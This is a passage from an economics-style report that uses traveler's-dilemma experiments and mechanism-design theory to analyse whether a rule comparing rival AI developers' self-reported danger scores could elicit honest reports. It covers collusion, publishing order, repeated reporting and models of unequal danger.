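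The penalty also stayed at 5 throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a large one would overcome people's tendency to tell the truth. The Virginia results suggest it might, since large penalties drove claims down to the minimum. To learn whether some intermediate penalty discourages understatement without causing everyone to overstate, a regulator would need an experiment that varies both the true value and the penalty.

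### Would companies play like students?

AI developers could hire economists and lawyers to work out their reports, but professional knowledge of game theory doesn't seem to lead people to the equilibrium. For *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original game. Each of the 51 entrants submitted a strategy to use against the other 50. One entrant, drawn at random, would receive $20 times his or her average payoff.

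Of the 45 who chose a single number, only three chose 2. Ten chose 100, and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. Under the mirrored rule with *B* = 2, those 33 entrants would have reported danger scores from 0 to 5. They had good reason to ignore the theory, because experts who expect other experts to make high claims do well by making high claims themselves. The entrant who won the draw had averaged $85 and received $1,700, whereas a claim of 2 can earn at most $4.

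Law students behaved similarly. Holt reports that a class at Virginia claimed around 180 cents on average with a 10-cent penalty, equivalent to a danger score of 17. He used their claims for the opponents in an online version of the game. A Nobel-winning economist who played it kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than the law student who had faced the same opponents.

Companies also make decisions in groups, and discussion might lead people to follow the argument further. In Holt's classroom game, ten teams of two played with a 10-cent penalty and claimed an average of 146 in the last round, a danger score of 45. Individuals facing the same penalty in the 1999 experiment averaged around 178, a danger score of 18. The difference is large, but ten teams in one outdoor class are too few to show that groups generally behave this way. When the penalty rose to 50 cents, the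 teams reached 80 within several rounds, as the individuals had.

The experiments differ most from the AI industry in how long the players deal with each other. Capra and her colleagues changed the students' partners every round, so nobody could build trust or punish a partner who undercut them. AI developers face the same few competitors for years. Van Huyck and colleagues tested a related game in 1990 that provides some evidence on lasting relationships. Each player chose an effort level, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort in the group. The game had no bonus for undercutting, so it resembles the mirrored rule with *B* below 1, where any matching pair of reports is stable.

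According to Holt, pairs who stayed together settled on the highest effort, which was best for both of them. Pairs who kept changing partners ended up in the middle of the range. In groups of 14 to 16, effort fell to the lowest level even though the members stayed together. For two developers, the equivalent of the highest effort is a shared report of zero danger. With a small bonus, a rule that compared the same two companies every year would therefore give them a good chance of settling on zero. This would be harder if the regulator compared 15 companies at once.

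## Can any penalty based on the reports alone produce the truth?

Under the mirrored rule, a large bonus leads developers to overstate the danger, and a small one lets them agree to deny it. If developers care only about their burden, no formula based on the reports alone can make the truth the only equilibrium, and the proof is short.

### Why changing the formula doesn't help

Suppose a regulator finds a rule whose only equilibrium gives an accepted score of 40 when two models both deserve 40. In that equilibrium, neither developer can get a lighter burden by changing its own report. Now suppose both models deserve 70 instead. The regulator can't see the true score, so the rule assigns the same burdens to the same reports, and the developers still want the lightest burden they can get. The reports that gave a score of 40 are therefore still an equilibrium, and the rule can't guarantee a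 score of 70 when the models deserve 70.

This argument holds whatever the size of the penalty or the number of developers, and it still holds if developers score each other's models or report in several rounds. It assumes only state-independent preferences, meaning that each developer ranks the possible outcomes in the same order whatever the truth is. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, point out that such preferences also arise in court. A judge wants the defendant's payment to match the damage, but the defendant wants to pay less, however much damage there was.

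Regulators and companies often learn hidden facts by offering a menu of options. An insurer can sell a cheap policy with little coverage and an expensive one with more, and customers who expect to make claims tend to choose the second. Caffera and colleagues explain that a menu works only if people's preferences among the options depend on the hidden fact. AI developers would all choose the lightest burden, whether their models were harmless or dangerous, so their choices wouldn't reveal which. Caffera and colleagues also prove that the travelers will report honestly only if there are at least occasional inspections.

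In the Toronto experiment, participants' claims rose with the true price even though the payment rule ignored it, apparently because they cared about more than money. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only when the truth has no effect on how people rank their choices. If developers also dislike lying, the proof doesn't apply to them.

### Maskin's condition

*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999), first circulated in 1977, gives a general test, called monotonicity, for whether a planner's goal is achievable. Suppose an outcome is right in one state of the world. If the state changes and the outcome does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking, monotonicity requires it to be right in the new state too.

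Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) give a short proof in *Implementation Theory* that every achievable goal must pass this test. If the outcome of a Nash equilibrium doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes, nobody gains a reason to change their choice, so the equilibrium survives. If the rule always gives the right outcome, this outcome must therefore also be right in the new state.

The regulator's goal fails the monotonicity test. Suppose the models' true score is 40, and the regulator assigns 40. If the true score changes to 70, the developers like a score of 40 as much as they did before, so monotonicity requires the regulator to keep assigning 40, which is now 30 points too low.

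Economists have found ways around monotonicity, for example by having players move in turn or by assuming that they avoid choices that can hurt them but never help. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, these methods make many more goals achievable, but not all. A goal that calls for different outcomes in two states is still achievable only if at least one player ranks some pair of outcomes differently in those states. Developers who always want a lighter burden rank outcomes the same way in every state, so even these methods can't achieve such a goal with them.

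Legal liability could make a developer report honestly even without a rival. Suppose a developer expects to pay two points in damages for every point by which its accepted score understates the danger. If its model deserves 70, a score of 40 would bring 40 points of burden and 60 in damages, so the developer would prefer a score of 70, which brings only 70 points of burden. If the model deserves 40, it would prefer 40. This works only because the developer expects a court to discover the danger later, so its payoff no longer depends on the reports alone.

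### Penalizing both developers when they disagree

The proof doesn't exclude rules that have truth-telling as one of several equilibria. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a simple one for three or more players who all know the same fact. The planner asks each player for the fact and ignores a lone dissenter. When everyone gives the same answer, nobody can change the result alone, so everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is everyone telling the same lie. Economists who study such rules therefore usually ask for full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to give the right outcome.

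With only two developers, the obvious approach is to penalize both whenever their reports differ. Suppose both models deserve 40, the regulator accepts the higher report, and each developer loses 20 points if the reports don't match. Two honest developers get 60 points each. If one developer reports 40, the other would get only 40 points by reporting 30 and 30 points by reporting 50. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, as it would be with any penalty above zero.

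The same is true of every other shared report. If both developers report 0, each gets 100 points. If one of them then told the truth, the accepted score would rise to 40 and both would be penalized, leaving them with 40 points each. A larger penalty would punish this honesty more, so it would help enforce an agreement to report 0, unlike a large bonus under the mirrored rule.

Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, tested a penalty for mismatched reports in Munich. Groups of three watched the same video of a die roll, chatted for up to five minutes, and were then each asked to privately enter the number they had seen. A 5 paid the most, a 6 paid nothing, and nobody in the group earned anything unless all three entries matched. All 39 groups agreed on a number, which was false in 35 cases.

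The penalty didn't cause the lying, since 30 of another 39 groups also agreed on a lie when members could chat but didn't have to give matching reports. Among people who reported alone, 62 percent lied. Kocher and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the conversation, in which group members offered more arguments for lying than for honesty. A penalty for disagreement didn't prevent this, and developers that share lawyers, trade associations and former employees have many opportunities to talk.

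A similar penalty works even worse when honest reports would usually differ. Pacific Standard's *We are all dirty dirty liars* describes an experiment in which two players each rolled a die and earned money only if they reported the same number. Over 20 rounds, pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches, compared with the 3.33 expected from honest reports.

### A rule that needs only a little honesty

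Kartik and colleagues found a rule that makes the truth the only result, provided that one player slightly prefers honesty. One player, here called the decider, makes a report that settles the outcome. The other, the checker, reports on the same fact. If the reports differ, only the decider pays a fine. The checker's report can't change the outcome or its own payment, so even a slight dislike of lying makes it tell the truth.

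The paper illustrates the rule with two possible states and general symbols for the payoffs. This report's own example, below, uses numbers for two developers whose models both deserve a score of 80, when the only possible scores are 40 and 80. The decider's report sets the score for both developers, the fine is 50 points, and the checker values telling the truth at 1 point.

| | Checker reports 80 (true) | Checker reports 40 (false) |
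|---|---|---|
| **Decider reports 80 (true)** | Decider 20, checker 21 | Decider −30, checker 20 |
| **Decider reports 40 (false)** | Decider 10, checker 61 | Decider 60, checker 60 |

The reasoning takes two rounds of elimination:

- Whatever the decider does, the checker gets one more point by reporting 80. It has 21 instead of 20 if the decider is honest, and 61 instead of 60 if the decider lies. A report of 40 is therefore never worthwhile for the checker, and the second column drops out.
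- The decider can work this out, so it expects the checker to report 80. It would get 20 points by reporting 80 and 10 by reporting 40, so it tells the truth too.

If the models deserved 40 instead, the checker's extra point would move to the other column. The checker would report 40, and the decider would have 60 points if it agreed and −30 if it didn't. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this rule because one point of the checker's payoff depends on the truth. That point gives the checker a reason to report truthfully, and the fine gives the decider a strong incentive to agree with the checker.

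The rule also has the advantage that nobody is fined if both players reason correctly. The decider needs to know only that the checker won't choose a report that is always worse for the checker, whereas the prediction of 100 under the mirrored rule depends on a much longer chain of reasoning. Kartik and colleagues also note that if both players prefer honesty, the planner can make either one the decider and the other the checker. The planner must still know how large a fine to set. It has to exceed the most the decider could save by lying, which is 40 points in the two-score example and 100 on the full scale, where a developer whose model deserved 100 could report 0.

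### Would a rival be an honest checker?

The general version of the rule requires what Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment, which means the planner must be able to make the decider worse off without affecting the checker. They show that fines usually satisfy this condition in standard economic models, where people care only about what they themselves receive. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so fining or delaying one can benefit another.

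Suppose, in the same example, that the checker gains 5 percent of what the decider loses through the fine, or 2.5 points. If the decider honestly reports 80, the checker gets 21 points by confirming it and 22.5 by falsely reporting 40, because the 2.5 points it gains from the decider's loss outweigh the 1 point it places on honesty. If the decider reports 40 instead, the checker gets 63.5 by reporting 80 and 60 by confirming the lie. The checker always prefers to contradict the decider, and the decider always wants to match the checker, so no pair of definite reports is stable.

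In the only equilibrium, both developers choose their reports at random. The decider tells the truth 70 percent of the time. The checker has a 90 percent chance of reporting 80, whether the true score is 40 or 80. With these probabilities, neither developer can gain by favoring one report over the other. The accepted score is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the true score is 40, a decider that reports 40 has a 90 percent chance of being fined.

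The rule works only if the checker values honesty more than what it gains from the decider's loss. On the full scale, where the fine must exceed 100 points, a checker that values honesty at 1 point must gain no more than about 1 percent of what its rival loses. That seems unlikely in an industry with few leading companies, since customers who leave one will often go to another. A larger fine would keep the decider honest more reliably, but it would also give the checker more to gain from a false report.

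The regulator could try to cancel the checker's gain by deducting points for disagreement. But the deduction would have to match the gain to within the value the checker places on honesty, which is 1 point here. If the regulator deducted 5 points when the checker gained only 2.5, the checker would lose 2.5 points by contradicting a lie and would prefer to confirm it.

Another problem is that honest deciders will sometimes be fined if checkers know their scores only roughly. Suppose an honest checker names the wrong score three times in ten. A decider whose model deserved 100 could save 100 points by reporting 0, and its risk of a fine would rise from 30 percent to nearly 100 percent. To deter that lie, the fine would have to be at least 143 points, and honest deciders would incur it three times in ten. The regulator could ignore small differences between the reports, but deciders could then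 understate the danger by that much without being fined.

The two developers may also cooperate. In the table, they get 60 points each if both report 40, compared with 20 and 21 if both tell the truth. The checker would benefit if it could convince the decider in advance that it would confirm a low score. It can't do this if they report only once and in secret, but developers that swap roles every year could take turns confirming each other's low scores.

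*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) shows how competition can affect people's reports on each other. The researchers paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to prepare letters and address envelopes for 30 minutes. The students then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality, and a professional letter carrier did the same to provide an objective measure. Almost 80 percent of the students' counts were correct when everyone earned a fixed amount per envelope, but fewer than half were correct when the most productive student won a $25 bonus and the students' assessments helped to choose the winner.

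The errors mostly hurt the strongest competitors. A student who had finished four more envelopes than the person counting could expect credit for only three of the extra four. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Still, a student who cared only about winning would have reported zero for every rival, so most students gave up some advantage to stay closer to the truth.

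In a third version, the students competed for the bonus but only the experimenter's assessment counted. False reports couldn't help anyone win, as separable punishment requires, yet fewer than 60 percent of the counts were correct. Carpenter and colleagues suspect an emotional reaction to competition. The effect on the overall assessments was small and only weakly significant, but it suggests that removing a rival's financial stake may not be enough to make the rival an impartial checker.

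### How much do people and companies dislike lying?

In experiments without a rival, people are more honest than economists long assumed. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Most of these studies asked people to roll a die or toss a coin in private and paid them according to the result they reported. Nobody could prove that any one person had lied, but the researchers could compare the reports with the results expected by chance. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest possible payment was $1, they typically took home 62 cents, compared with about 50 cents for honest reports.

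Higher stakes hardly changed this, with possible gains ranging from a few cents to $50. The exact level of honesty is less certain. *The truth about lies* (2019), another review of experiments on lying, found signs that researchers publish some results more readily than others. It also found that people lie more in laboratories than in the field.

The averages suggest that a checker with nothing at stake would often tell the truth. But how people behave when $50 is at stake is weak evidence of what a developer would do with months of sales at stake. In new experiments with more than 1,600 participants, Abeler and colleagues found that people want both to be honest and to look honest. When the chance of drawing the better-paid result rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, apparently because the claim had become more believable.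 People also lied less when the experimenter could see the true result. If nobody else had tested a rival's model, a developer's false report about it would be easy to believe, so concern for its reputation would do little to stop the developer from lying.

Companies also make such decisions in groups. In the Munich experiment, even groups whose three members had all reported honestly on their own usually lied after talking. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, covers almost 88,000 decisions by nearly 11,000 people. In an article about the findings, Leib describes dishonesty between collaborators as contagious, but adds that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm other people. AI developers could therefore be more honest about danger scores than students are about dice rolls, if their staff believe the danger is real.

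Most evidence from real companies comes from reports that outsiders could later check against other evidence. King's College London's *Oil and gas companies found to underreport greenhouse gas emissions* describes a comparison of 279 companies' reported emissions with measurements from satellites and other sensors. Of these companies, 75 had underreported by at least 20 percent. The underlying paper, *Emissions Dissonance*, concludes that companies' own reports are unlikely ever to be enough to base policy on.

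Companies' corrections of their own emissions figures show the same pattern. E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* covers an analysis of voluntary reports by 724 large American companies from 2010 to 2024. The companies later changed 58 percent of their estimates, usually upward. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations* found that the total understatement was more than twice the total overstatement. Many of these errors may have been honest, since emissions are hard to measure and the companies corrected the figures themselves, but honest mistakes alone should not favor the companies so consistently.

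Deliberate fraud is less common. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought its clients under extra scrutiny, and estimate that only a third of frauds normally come to light. Most large companies are apparently honest by this measure, but they have outside auditors and face prosecution if they lie. A checker under the rule that Kartik and colleagues propose would have no outside auditor and would not face prosecution for lying.

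## What changes when developers can see each other's reports?

The prediction that both developers will report 100 under the mirrored rule assumes that neither sees the other's report before filing its own. But California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new model before or when they deploy it, so a competitor that releases later can read that report before filing its own. If the reports contained danger scores and the mirrored rule applied to them, the predicted scores would be 0 and 1.

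Seeing a rival's report afterwards also matters, because companies that report every year can then punish each other for breaking an agreement. The regulator must see both reports to apply the rule. The calculations for developers below are original to this report.

### If one developer publishes first

Suppose again that both models deserve a score of 40 and *B* is 2. The first developer publishes a score *r*, and the second reads it before choosing its own. The second developer's best reply is still to report one point higher, for a payoff of 101 − *r*. If the first has reported 100, the second can do no better than match it.

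The first developer can work this out in advance. If it publishes any score *r* below 100, the accepted score will be *r* + 1 and the developer will incur the penalty, leaving it with 97 − *r* points. Publishing the true score of 40 would leave it with 57 points, and publishing 100 would leave it with none. Its best choice is to publish 0, which leaves it with 97. The second developer then reports 1 and gets 101.

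When developers publish their reports in turn, the penalty no longer discourages understatement, because the first developer loses the same 2 points whether it reports 0, 40 or 99. It can only try to keep the accepted score low. If two models each deserve a score of 90, secret reports would overstate the danger by 10 points in equilibrium, while reports published in turn would understate it by 89. Both developers would report 0 without any comparison, so the rule would raise the accepted score by only 1 point when reports are published in turn.

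The second developer might try to prevent this by threatening to report 100 whatever it reads. If the first developer believed the threat, it would report 100 as well. Neither could then gain by changing its plan alone, so two reports of 100 are still a Nash equilibrium. But once the first developer had published 0, carrying out the threat would leave the second with 2 points instead of 101. Game theorists usually set aside equilibria that depend on such threats and keep only subgame perfect equilibria, in which every player would still want to follow its plan at each stage of the game.

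An honest second developer would do more good than a threat. If it read a report of 0 and reported the true 40, the accepted score would be correct and it would collect the bonus. But it would finish with 62 points, 39 fewer than if it had reported 1. The possibility of an honest rival would also do little to make the first developer honest. Suppose the first developer thinks its rival may report 40 whatever it reads, and will otherwise report one point more than the first developer did. The first developer does best by reporting 0 unless it thinks the chance that its rival is honest is above about 93 percent. Above that, its best report is 41, which overstates the danger.

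Raising the bonus doesn't change the reports until *B* exceeds 99, because the first developer gets 99 − *B* by publishing 0 and nothing by publishing 100. The penalty would then be about as large as the heaviest possible burden, and the regulator would again receive 100 for every model.

Below that point, a larger bonus mostly makes publishing last more attractive. The second developer finishes 2*B* points ahead of the first, which is 4 points when *B* is 2 and 100 points when *B* is 50. Companies that report when they release a model would have a reason to let a competitor release first. Some regulators might welcome the delay, but it wouldn't make the reports more accurate.

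A coarser scale helps a little, because the second developer has to go up by a whole step. If the levels are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and the bonus is 30, the first developer would report 0 and the second 25. The regulator would then accept 25 for every pair of models, including those that deserved 100.

### If developers can revise drafts until a deadline

A regulator might instead let both developers file drafts, read each other's and revise them until a closing date, with only the final versions counting. In *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, Kamada and Kandori (2019) study players who get chances to revise at the same random moments. In one example, two firms post prices before a market opens and can adjust them until it does. Each firm keeps its price high as long as the other does, and both switch to the competitive price for good if either cheats.

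Whether firms can keep prices up depends on how much one firm can gain from a tiny price cut. If the products are identical, even a tiny cut wins all the customers, and the firms can't keep prices up. If customers clearly prefer one product or another, a small cut attracts only a few of them. In one such case, the firms earn 96 percent of what they would under full collusion.

The mirrored rule resembles the market with identical products, because a developer that reports one point more than its rival wins the entire bonus. Close to the deadline, each developer will probably get no further chance to revise, so it reports 100, as it would in secret. Both can foresee this, so an earlier draft can't influence later ones and matters only if no other chance to revise comes. The same reasoning leads both developers to report 100 in that draft too, and in every draft before it. With *B* = 2, a fixed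 deadline and simultaneous revisions therefore lead both developers back to reporting 100.

Visible drafts are more dangerous when the bonus is smaller than one step of the scale. With *B* = 0.5 and secret reports, it is stable for both developers to report truthfully, but also for both to report 0, which is the outcome they both like best. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) prove in *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* that players will almost certainly reach an outcome they all like best if they revise at separate random moments, can see each other's latest choice and have enough time.

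Their proof has two steps. First, once both drafts are at 0, neither developer will change its own, because it might not get another chance to change it back. Second, a developer can therefore set its draft to 0 and leave it there, knowing that its rival will follow at the next opportunity. This differs from ordinary talk before a game, where promises carry no risk, because the developers could be stuck with mismatched reports. Calcagno and colleagues point out that revisions have no effect if the players can't see them. A regulator that let developers correct their drafts would therefore have good reason to keep those drafts secret.

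### If developers know the order but not the numbers

Even when reports are secret, developers may know who reported first. In the formal analysis, knowing this makes no difference. Monica Capra and Charles Holt, who had studied the size of the penalty in 1999, tested the effect of order with Po-Hsuan Lin in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*.

The experiment had 108 participants, recruited at the Claremont Colleges in California in the autumn of 2025. Claims ran from $4 to $8 in steps of 50 cents, and the bonus and penalty were $1 each. Everyone played once with simultaneous claims and once with sequential claims, without learning any results in between. In the sequential version, the second traveler knew that the first had already made a claim but didn't know the amount. The only equilibrium in both versions is for both travelers to claim $4.

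The table's last column converts the average claims to danger scores, where $8 is 0 and $4 is 100. The bonus is 25 points on that scale.

| | Average claim | Share claiming $4 | Equivalent danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movers | $5.57 | 37% | 61 |
| Second movers | $6.14 | 15% | 47 |
| Simultaneous claims | $5.94 | 26% | 52 |

The researchers tested two theories, and neither predicted that first movers would claim less. Both assume that people may treat an earlier move as visible to others even when it isn't. If claims were visible, the first traveler would claim $8 and the second $7.50, for the same reason that developers who publish in turn would report 0 and 1.

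The older theory uses the game with visible claims to choose among the equilibria of the game with hidden claims. Claims of $8 and $7.50 aren't an equilibrium when claims are hidden, because the first traveler could do better by undercutting the second, so the theory predicts that order will have no effect. The newer theory doesn't require the result to be an equilibrium. It assumes that first movers act as if the second traveler will see their claim and undercut it, so they should give up on avoiding the penalty and claim $8. Second movers should anticipate this and claim $7.50.

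In the experiment, first movers were closer to the equilibrium than second movers. 33 percent of first movers claimed less than they did when both players claimed simultaneously, and 19 percent claimed more. Capra, Holt and Lin suggest that going first makes people think harder about the other player's reasoning. They cite an earlier hide-and-seek experiment in which first movers also reasoned further. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test it separately.

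The difference between first and second movers' claims is unlikely to be due to chance, but there is weaker evidence that either group's claims differed from those in the simultaneous version. The average claim across both travelers was $5.86 in the sequential version and $5.94 in the simultaneous one. Announcing an order for secret reports might therefore change which developer reports more danger without much changing the overall level of reported danger. The participants had no true value to report, so a first mover's lower claim was no more accurate than a second mover's higher one.

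The experiment never let the second traveler see the first claim, so it doesn't test the prediction of 0 and 1. Reaching that outcome takes much less reasoning than reaching the equilibrium in secret reports. The second developer only has to choose the best reply to a report it can see, and the first only has to anticipate that reply. Players who reason only a few steps ahead could therefore still get there.

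### If the same developers report every year

Developers that report in secret may still see each other's scores once the regulator publishes them, which lets them reward and punish each other in later reports. Suppose two developers report every year and tacitly agree to report 0 until either one reports more, and then to report 100 in every later year. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, and *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses it to work out when cooperation can last.

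Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a developer today places on a point it will receive next year. If both keep the agreement, each gets 100 points a year, and the whole series is worth

100 + 100*δ* + 100*δ*² + … = 100 / (1 − *δ*).

The best way to break the agreement is to report 1 while the rival reports 0. This brings 99 + *B* points in the first year and nothing afterwards, because both developers then report 100. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

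100 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 99 + *B*, which means *δ* ≥ (*B* − 1) / (99 + *B*).

This punishment makes collusion as easy as any punishment could. A developer can always guarantee itself at least 0 points by reporting 100, so its rival can't threaten it with anything worse over the long run.

The same calculation applies to an agreement to report the truth. If both models deserve 40, two truthful developers each get 60 points a year instead of 100, so each has less to lose by cheating.

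| Bonus and penalty, *B* | Gain from cheating once | Lowest *δ* that sustains reports of 0 | Lowest *δ* that sustains truthful reports of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) interprets *δ* as the probability that the players will meet again. On that reading, the developers could sustain reports of 0 if they think the chance of another round is at least about 1 percent when *B* = 2, or about one in three when *B* = 50. Even one in three is still a low requirement for companies that expect to compete for years.

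A larger bonus makes collusion harder. Economists often take a higher minimum *δ* as a sign that players are less likely to cooperate, even when they are patient enough to. But a regulator would need a very large bonus to rule collusion out. If developers value next year's points at 90 percent of this year's, *B* would have to exceed 901, about nine times the heaviest possible burden.

Patient developers won't necessarily collude, because both reporting 100 every year is still an equilibrium, as are many patterns between that and collusion. Honest reporting is one of these equilibria if the developers are patient enough, but reporting 0 earns them more and takes less patience to sustain. Developers that publish one after the other hardly need an agreement. One gets 97 points and the other 101, so if they alternate who publishes first, each averages 99 points a year, one fewer than with perfect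 collusion.

If the developers knew which year would be the last, their agreement would in theory collapse whenever *B* is above 1. In the last year, neither would have any future cooperation to lose, so both would report 100. Restraint in the year before would then earn them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Real companies might not reason that far, since few people in the experiments did.

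The end date has to be certain for this to work. Kamada and Kandori give the example of two samurai hired to defend a village from bandits. The bandits will attack only once, on a night nobody can predict, and each samurai would rather hide while the other fights. But every night each can see whether the other has turned up at the gate. The threat that one will stop turning up if the other hides can keep them both coming, just as it could if there were a battle every night.

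Developers would have the same opportunity if a regulator let them revise visible drafts and then closed the filing on a surprise date. If the regulator has a fixed chance *p* of closing it on any given day, and the developers don't mind waiting a few days for their points, the chance of another day, 1 − *p*, takes the place of *δ*. With *B* = 2, the developers could keep both drafts at 0 as long as *p* was no higher than about 99 percent. The surprise date would therefore help the developers collude, even though regulators sometimes use surprise to stop people from gaming a deadline.

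### Why hiding the reports does not hide cheating

Collusion depends on each developer being able to tell whether the other has kept to the agreement. Keeping the reports secret, even after the regulator has acted on them, doesn't prevent this, because the bonuses and penalties under the mirrored rule show each developer how its rival's report compares with its own. A developer that receives a penalty learns that its rival reported more danger, and one that receives neither a bonus nor a penalty learns that the reports matched. If a developer reported 0 but carries the burden for a score of 1, it also learns that its rival reported exactly 1.

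The regulator could delay the payments. Suppose five yearly rounds of reports pass before the developers learn anything about the first one, and the regulator adds enough interest to keep the bonus and penalty at full value. A cheat could then collect the bonus five times before its rival responded, so the developers would have to be more patient to resist cheating. The condition becomes *δ*⁵ ≥ (*B* − 1) / (99 + *B*). The lowest *δ* that sustains reports of 0 rises from 0.01 to 0.40 when *B* is 2, and from 0.33 to 0.80 when *B* is 50.

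This would make collusion much harder, especially with a large bonus. But the regulator would also have to hide the accepted score for five years, which is difficult if it uses the score to decide on safeguards and delays. A company that has to add safeguards will want to know why, and it may have a legal right to ask. Waiting to impose these requirements would keep the score secret, but the dangerous model would be in use without the safeguards in the meantime.

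Companies can also learn about each other's models without the regulator. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These capabilities include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, both of which a danger score would measure. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that the firms had shared such information and that it had helped them make their models safer.

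This exchange is legitimate and has an obvious benefit. Knowing what a rival's model can do is different from knowing what score the rival will report. The exchange would bring developers closer to Basu's assumption that each player knows the true value of the other's goods. But companies discussing dangerous capabilities could also start discussing how to report them. Such a conversation could carry an antitrust risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, after Anthropic's chief executive had suggested a narrow government waiver for some safety discussions.

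### If no single regulator sees both reports

Hiding developers' reports from each other is useful only if one authority can still compare them. If two developers report confidentially to different authorities that can't share the reports, nobody can tell which report is higher or award the bonus. Each developer then bears only the burden that comes with its own reported score, so it does best by reporting 0.

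According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must already send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office could in principle compare summaries from several developers, but the companies would first need to measure risk on a common scale.

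Occasional comparison between authorities would be a poor substitute. Suppose two authorities compare the reports they receive with probability *q*. If they do, the mirrored rule applies; otherwise, each developer carries the burden for its own report. If both developers would report 0, one that switches to 1 adds a point to its burden and gets the bonus *B* only if the authorities compare reports, so its average gain is *qB* − 1. With *B* = 2, both reporting 0 is stable if the authorities compare reports at most half the time.

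Two reports of 100 are much harder to sustain. A developer that drops from 100 to 0 avoids 100 points of burden if the reports aren't compared and loses *B* if they are. It will stay at 100 only if *q*, the chance of comparison, is at least 100 / (100 + *B*), which is 98 percent when *B* is 2 and 67 percent when *B* is 50. When *B* is 2 and *q* is between 50 and 98 percent, no pair of definite reports is stable, and the developers would have to vary their reports unpredictably.

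To stop developers from responding to each other's scores, a single authority would have to collect both reports before either company published its own. If the companies released their models months apart, the authority would have to either withhold the first report from the public until the second was ready or ask the second developer to score an unfinished model.

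## What happens when the developers' models are not equally dangerous?

Unlike the travelers' antiques, AI models are rarely identical, so the mirrored rule can penalize a developer for an honest report. The calculations for developers below are original to this report.

### The safer model earns the penalty

Suppose one model has a true score of 20 and the other 60, both developers report honestly, and *B* is 2. The accepted score is 60 for both. The developer of the more dangerous model collects the bonus and finishes with 42 points. The other developer finishes with 38, and could have done better only by exaggerating its model's risk. It would have received 80 if the regulator had judged its model alone.

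| Safer developer reports | Accepted score | Safer developer's points | Honest rival's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | 60 | 38 | 42 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 61 | 61 | 41 | 37 |

The developer's best reply is 61, about three times the true score. The rival can then report 62, and the reports climb to 100 as they did when the models were equally dangerous, because the payoffs don't depend on the true scores.

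Even if every developer reported honestly, the rule would discourage safety work. Two developers whose models both have a risk score of 60 get 40 points each. If one spends money to lower its model's score to 20, it gets 38 points and its rival gets 42. The rival then has a reason to improve its model, since lowering that score from 60 to 40 would raise its total from 42 to 62, but a developer that already has the safer model gains nothing by making it safer.

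The penalty accounts for only 2 of the 42 points that the safer developer loses. The other 40 come from being assigned its rival's score. An obvious fix is to assign each developer its own score.

### If each developer bears only its own score

Under this version, a developer that reports *r* bears *r* points of burden whatever its rival reports, and the comparison of the two reports only determines who gets the bonus and who gets the penalty. With *B* = 10 and honest reports of 20 and 60, the safer developer gets 70 points and the other gets 50. The safer developer now finishes ahead, although it is still penalized for being safer.

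The honest reports don't last, though. The developer of the more dangerous model could report 0, accept the penalty and finish with 90 points instead of 50. Its rival would then do best by reporting 1, which brings 109. The first developer could answer with 2, and the two would keep raising their reports in turn until one of them reported about 20. Overtaking would then add as much burden as the lead was worth, so the other developer would do at least as well by reporting 0, and the cycle would start again. Under the mirrored rule, a developer that had fallen behind could catch up without adding to its burden, because its rival's report already set that burden, but now each step up takes a point off its score.

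Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. Companies that spend money lobbying for the same contract are in one. Here the bid is the reported danger, and the prize is 2*B*, the difference between receiving the bonus and paying the penalty.

If reports can take any value, the solution is for each developer to choose a number from 0 to 2*B* at random, with every number equally likely. Against such a rival, a developer that reports *r* in that range wins with probability *r*/2*B*, so its expected share of the prize is *r*, which exactly cancels its burden of *r*. Every report in the range therefore earns 100 − *B* on average, and neither developer can do better by changing its strategy alone.

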